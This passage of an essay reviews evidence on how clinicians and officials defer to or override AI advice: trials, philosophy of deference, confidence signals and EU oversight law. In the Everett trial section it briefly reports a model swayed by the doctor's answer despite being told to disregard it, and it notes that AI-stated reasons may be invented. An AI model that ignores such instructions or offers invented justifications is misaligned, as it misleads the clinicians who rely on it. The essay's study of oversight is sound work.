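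In an earlier study of about 40,000 visits at these clinics, staff with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors (*AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, 2025). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients recovered better (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who practise after a three-year diploma, to work with or without the tool, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for two weeks.

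Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the records found that officers with the tool more often wrote down an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But treatment failed in 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients seen by officers without the tool. After adjustment for the uneven spread of the two groups across clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 in the tool's favour (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could be anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Most of the patients had infections or other common complaints, and nearly all of them got better with or without the tool, which left little room for improvement.

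Ranji is right that this trial should make people wary of studies that score only diagnoses and plans. The trial is weaker evidence against the essay, because it tested officers using AI rather than AI alone, and the officers often departed from good advice. An expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all. The panel thought 716 of these decisions were unjustified, so at least 521 unjustified decisions departed from the advice in some way. Emanuel could argue that the patients would have done better if the officers had deferred, though nobody knows whether they would have.

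### Sharing the work in Swedish breast screening

A much larger trial in Sweden shows that people and AI can work well together. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in breast screening there. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or a new one. In the new routine, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them.

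Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the group with AI and 73.8% in the group without it, with no more false alarms. In earlier results, the new routine cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so a better test of benefit is how many women discover a cancer between two screenings. These cancers are often ones that the first screening missed or that grow quickly. They were 12% less common with AI. That difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that reducing the radiologists' work harmed the women's health.

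Besides marking suspicious areas, the software in this trial allocated the second radiologist's time, which few of the laboratory experiments tried. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial cannot show how the software alone would have compared with the software and radiologists together. But it does show that a hospital can gain a great deal from AI without settling that question first.

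### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Most of these studies test which arrangement gives the most right answers. Philosophers have asked how a reasonable person should treat the opinion of someone or something more likely to be right. On one view, called preemption and associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the authority's opinion should replace the person's own reasons. This is deference in the strict sense. On the total evidence view, she should weigh the authority's opinion together with her own reasons.

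The main argument for preemption is that if an authority is reliably right more often than a professional, any compromise between their opinions will tend to make her less accurate than deferring would. In the override formula, a person who always defers has a *u* and a *c* of zero and is right exactly as often as the machine. The argument is sound for anyone whose overrides fail the test, like the people who judged hotel reviews, but not for the bird-watchers, who did better than the AI by weighing its answers against their own.

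Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that preemption is riskier with AI than with human experts. A user who knows that a system has an excellent record may wrongly assume that it has already considered everything she knows. A human expert often hesitates or contradicts herself when a question is beyond her expertise, but an AI may show no such sign. Human experts can also usually give reasons, whereas a doctor who adopts an unexplained AI output gives up her own reasons without getting any to replace them.

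Lange therefore prefers the total evidence view, but the rule he derives from it involves little weighing. A user should defer to a system with a proven record unless one of four conditions holds:

| Reason not to defer | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside what the system has been tested on | A tool tested on adults flags a child's scan |
| There are signs of bias or repeated errors | The tool has used out-of-date kidney results twice this week |
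| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A specialist with an equally good record reads the scan differently |
| The user has evidence that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions an allergy that is not in her record |

In ordinary cases, where none of these conditions is present, Lange's user acts like someone who accepts preemption. This is an advantage because Agarwal's radiologists show that skilled people can go badly wrong when they have to weigh an AI's opinion in every case. Checking four conditions is easier than working out how much two readings of the same X-ray overlap.

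The fourth condition is the rule's weak point, because a doctor can nearly always think of something the AI may not have considered, such as how tired the patient looked. The clinicians whom Meehl and his colleagues described found exceptions this way. Meehl's broken-leg example sets a stricter test. The doctor must be able to establish the new fact with near certainty, and it must be important enough to change the answer whatever else is true. An allergy to the recommended drug meets both requirements, but a patient's tired appearance usually doesn't.

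### When doctor and machine disagree

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) distinguish three responses that others have proposed when a doctor and an AI disagree. The doctor can defer to the AI, overrule it, or ask another human for a second opinion. Pozzi and colleagues find shortcomings in all three and argue that the right response depends on the kind of disagreement.

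When a doctor and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. Suppose that the AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 80, and that their errors are independent. Both will be wrong in 2 cases, only the AI will be right in 18, and only the doctor will be right in 8, so the AI is right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or about 69%. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the AI is right in a larger share of their disagreements. For example, if both are wrong in 5 cases, it is right in 15 of 20 disagreements, or 75%. A doctor who knows only these overall figures should therefore defer to the AI.

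A professional usually knows more than the machine's overall accuracy, because she also knows what kind of disagreement she has with it. The best Stockholm product was fairly accurate overall, but when the first reader had seen nothing, most of its flags were false, so a radiologist who always deferred to those flags would usually have been wrong. A radiologist needs to know how often the tool has been right in similar disagreements, and few hospitals could tell her.

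A second opinion makes most sense when the stakes are high and disagreements are rare. It would be expensive with a tool that raises as many false alarms as the one used in US teleradiology.

Other disagreements are about goals rather than facts. An AI might recommend a course of chemotherapy because it gives a woman of 84 the best chance of living another two years. Her doctor might advise against it because the patient wants above all to be well enough to attend a wedding next month. The doctor can defer to the AI on her chances of survival and still reject its plan, much as Virginia's judges could accept a young offender's risk score and still be lenient.

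## Measures meant to keep human judgement independent

A doctor needs her own view of the patient to accept an AI's forecast but reject its plan. Designers have tried to protect that view by having the AI explain its recommendations, rating how far to trust each one, and making the doctor decide before seeing them. Legislators have required human review, and unions want staff to have a right to override the AI. Researchers have run experiments on the designs but hardly any on the legal measures.

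### Explanations

An explanation of a machine's advice should reveal when the advice is bad. If the explanation shows that software diagnosed pneumonia from the part of an X-ray containing the patient's shoulder, a doctor should notice that something is wrong.

In a 2023 experiment on acute respiratory failure, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether showing clinicians the basis for an AI model's prediction reduces the harm when the model is biased. They made some of the models biased, so that one, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Some clinicians saw only the prediction, while others also saw a heat map of the X-ray areas that had influenced it. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the heat map and by 9.1 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

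Later studies give little more support to heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans alone, then with an AI's prediction, then with the prediction and a heat map. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, but only to 88.5% when the heat map was added. The second increase was not statistically significant, and even a real gain could have come from looking at the scans again.

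A heat map shows which parts of an image the software relied on, but the doctor still has to decide what is there. If the map highlights a shadow on the lung, the highlighting looks the same whether the shadow is pneumonia or something else.

Studies that favour explanations have often not tested whether they help people reject wrong advice. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated heat maps as understandable and trustworthy, but their opinions cannot show whether the maps improve decisions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured decisions but tested only correct advice. In such a study, anything that makes clinicians trust the AI more will raise their accuracy, including an explanation that would mislead them when the AI is wrong. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government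 algorithms*, cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations.

There is also a philosophical case for explanations. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that a doctor can learn from a transparent AI much as she learns from arguing with a colleague. In their example, she favours one treatment and the AI recommends another. She sees that the AI gave weight to the patient's ethnicity, looks into it and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. She then changes her mind for a reason she understands. If the AI is opaque but has a better record than hers, she must either reject its advice, which is probably worse for the patient, or act against her own judgement without knowing why it might be wrong.

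This argument applies only to explanations that reflect how the system reached its answer, and Lim and colleagues accept that the most capable models may never provide them. They compare an AI that invents plausible justifications to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend all her decisions. A chatbot's stated reasons may also be invented. They treat transparency as one advantage among several, so a hospital could accept their argument and still buy a more accurate opaque tool.

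Lim and colleagues think Jabbour's result shows a need for better explanations and better training in how to read them. They may be right, but so far they are mostly hoping that future tools will be better.

### A traffic light for advice

A confidence signal is simpler than an explanation. It shows the doctor when to be careful, without showing why the advice might be wrong.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues had found in an earlier trial that even doctors trained in AI did worse when its advice contained errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports their test of signals showing how far to trust such advice. They gave 72 AI-trained doctors six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy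 on standard medical tests, plus a red, orange or green light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. The group with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the colour of the light depended on how confident three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated themselves in the recommendation. The light was red if their average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three ratings were 100%, and orange otherwise. One low rating might therefore not be enough to turn the light red. If the usual accuracy is 85% and two models give ratings of 100%, the third rating has to be below 55% for the light to turn red.

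GPT-5.1 was rating advice that came from ChatGPT-5.1, so it was partly checking itself. This probably mattered less in the trial than it would in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors and GPT-5.1 had a fair chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, GPT-5.1 may be just as confident in it. The other two models may share the mistake if they were trained on similar material.

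The higher scores could mean that doctors thought harder about the cases with a red light, or that they rejected any advice with a red light and accepted the rest. In the second case, they would be deferring to a panel of machines instead of one. An average score cannot distinguish these explanations, but a trial could, by sometimes showing a green light next to wrong advice. Doctors who were still using their own judgement would catch about as many of those errors as doctors who saw no light.

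Patients may gain even if doctors defer to the light. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10 of 100 recommendations, and the light is red for 7 of those 10 and for 9 of the 90 right ones. A doctor with time to check 16 recommendations will find 7 errors if she checks the red ones, but fewer than 2 on average if she picks 16 at random. But if a doctor who used to check all 100 now trusts every light that isn't red, 3 errors will reach her patients unchecked.

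The trial also gave the same doctors both the test accuracy and the lights, so it cannot show which of them helped.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The most direct way to keep a doctor's judgement independent is to have her commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse. In the trial, 70 US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers instructed the AI, a version of GPT-4, to set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed.

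| How the answer came about | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% |
| Doctor decided first, then saw the AI's answer | 82% |
| Doctor saw the AI's answer first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect only differences of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

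That result is weak evidence against deciding first, because this AI was usually right and a doctor who anchors on a good answer does well. Deciding first is meant to protect doctors when the AI is wrong, and the researchers planted no errors to test that. Green cites laboratory experiments in which people worked better with an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

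Committing to an answer first does not stop a doctor from deferring to the AI afterwards. Fourteen of the 43 doctors who decided first never questioned the AI about its answer, yet all 14 changed something after reading it. Across all 43 doctors, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer and fell in 12.

The order also affects the AI, which tended to repeat the doctors' diagnoses and plans when it saw them first. In a sample of 58 cases, the recommended next steps overlapped completely 52% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 24% when the AI had. Everett and colleagues found that the doctor's answer sometimes influenced the model even when the model was explicitly instructed to disregard it. A hospital could avoid this by having the software produce its answer before it receives the doctor's, then hiding that answer until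 the doctor has committed to her own, so that agreement between the two is evidence that they are right.

Doctors took an average of 57 seconds longer per case when they decided before seeing the machine's advice, though this could also be due to chance. If the difference is real, a doctor with 40 such cases a day would spend an extra 38 minutes on them. Deciding first also keeps her in practice at making the judgement herself, and jurors may blame her less for a mistake. The hospital gets a record of what she thought before and after the advice.

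### What European law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation could try to escape the rule by having an employee approve every output. European data protection authorities have responded that human involvement must be more than a token gesture, but Green notes that no policy he examined defines what counts as meaningful involvement.

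In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An organisation therefore cannot rely on having a person sign at the end, because how much that person's decision depends on the machine also matters legally. The same reasoning could cover a risk score that caseworkers almost always follow, but the court did not specify how often they would have to follow it.

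The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation. The developer must also enable that person "to remain aware" of automation bias. For AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

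None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the earlier date applies to recruitment and the courts, and the later one to medical devices.

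Systems already in use on those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. A private hospital that buys a brain-bleed detector in 2027 could therefore use it for years even if it doesn't meet Article 14. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes a member of the European Parliament who expects companies to rush their riskiest systems onto the market before the rules take effect.

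The duty on automation bias will also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it falls on developers, while hospitals and other employers control causes of the bias such as workload. A developer may decide that a warning in the manual is enough. A single bad decision will rarely prove automation bias, since the doctor might have made the same mistake without the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the records for signs of inattention, such as approvals made too quickly.

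### Whether human review can legitimise bad tools

Green argues that requirements for human review can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. In his reading, the great majority of research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. The policies still reassure the public, so governments adopt tools they might otherwise have had to improve or reject. When a tool fails, the employee who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame.

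Green's clearest example is a Wisconsin case, *State v. Loomis*. The state's Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but allowed judges to consider it in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence, and that if it may change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was accurate and fair enough to do so.

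In another example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators made a bad mistake, but they had not chosen the system.

Green wants public agencies to publish their reasons for using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to win public approval before they start using it. He does not want to ban algorithms or remove people from decisions.

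Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, developers must take measures that actually reduce automation bias, and a warning about it is not enough. If courts agree, the law will require some of the evidence that Green finds missing. But a court would usually ask for it after something had gone wrong, whereas Green wants it before anyone uses the tool.

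Green is probably too pessimistic about people. Hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, as he acknowledges, and people often improve on an AI at tasks they are good at. But his objection is sound wherever officials assume, without testing, that human review works. In Poland's job centres, for example, review was mostly a formality.

### The right to override at work

A right to override does little good if employees can get into trouble for using it. Melissa Beebe, the nurse at UC Davis, faced that risk with her sepsis alert. Article 14 of the AI Act would require the developer to make an override possible. A separate article requires the organisation using the tool to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not specify whether a nurse may overrule an alert on her own.

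National Nurses United, a large US nurses' union, has campaigned for nurses to be able to rely on their professional judgement over AI and to have a say in how hospitals introduce it. A contract can provide for both, with an override clause that protects a nurse from discipline if she departs from a recommendation in good faith, and a consultation clause that requires the hospital to discuss a tool with staff before installing it. Nurses could then point out, for example, that a sepsis alert does not account for leukaemia.

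A state law could extend the same protection to staff without a union. The American Medical Association wants laws to protect doctors from liability when they reject AI advice, but such laws would not stop a hospital from disciplining a nurse.

The evidence for these rights is indirect. It comes mainly from Michigan's checklist project, which changed several things besides nurses' power to stop a doctor, and from comparing Kentucky's judges with Poland's clerks, whose jobs differ in much more than how easily they could override the machine.

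Staff who are free to override alerts will sometimes dismiss one that is right. A hospital could reduce that risk by asking nurses to examine the patient and record a short reason, whether they override the alert or follow it. If it asked this only for overrides, following the alert would remain the easier choice. Employers more often require extra work only for overrides. Allegheny County, for instance, requires a supervisor to approve them, a practice that Green thinks researchers should evaluate.

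### Which measures have the best evidence

This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each measure as protection against wrong advice.

| Rank | Measure | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confidence signals | A randomised trial with planted errors | Only 72 doctors, and real errors may be harder for the rating models to spot |
| 2 | Deciding first | Laboratory experiments | The medical trial found no overall advantage and planted no errors |
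| 3 | Right to override | Indirect, from checklists and bail decisions | The workplaces differed in many other ways |
| 4 | Legal duty of review | Staff caught errors in some workplaces | Review was a formality in others, and Article 14 does not apply yet |
| 5 | Explanations | Better results in some studies | Little protection in the large test with a biased AI |

Explanations rank last because researchers have tested them against wrong advice and found little benefit, while the legal measures remain largely untested. Confidence signals rank only slightly above deciding before seeing the AI's answer, because a second trial could easily reverse the order. A hospital could use both by having the doctor commit to an answer before showing her the AI's answer and its confidence rating. She could then use the rating to decide which disagreements to review.
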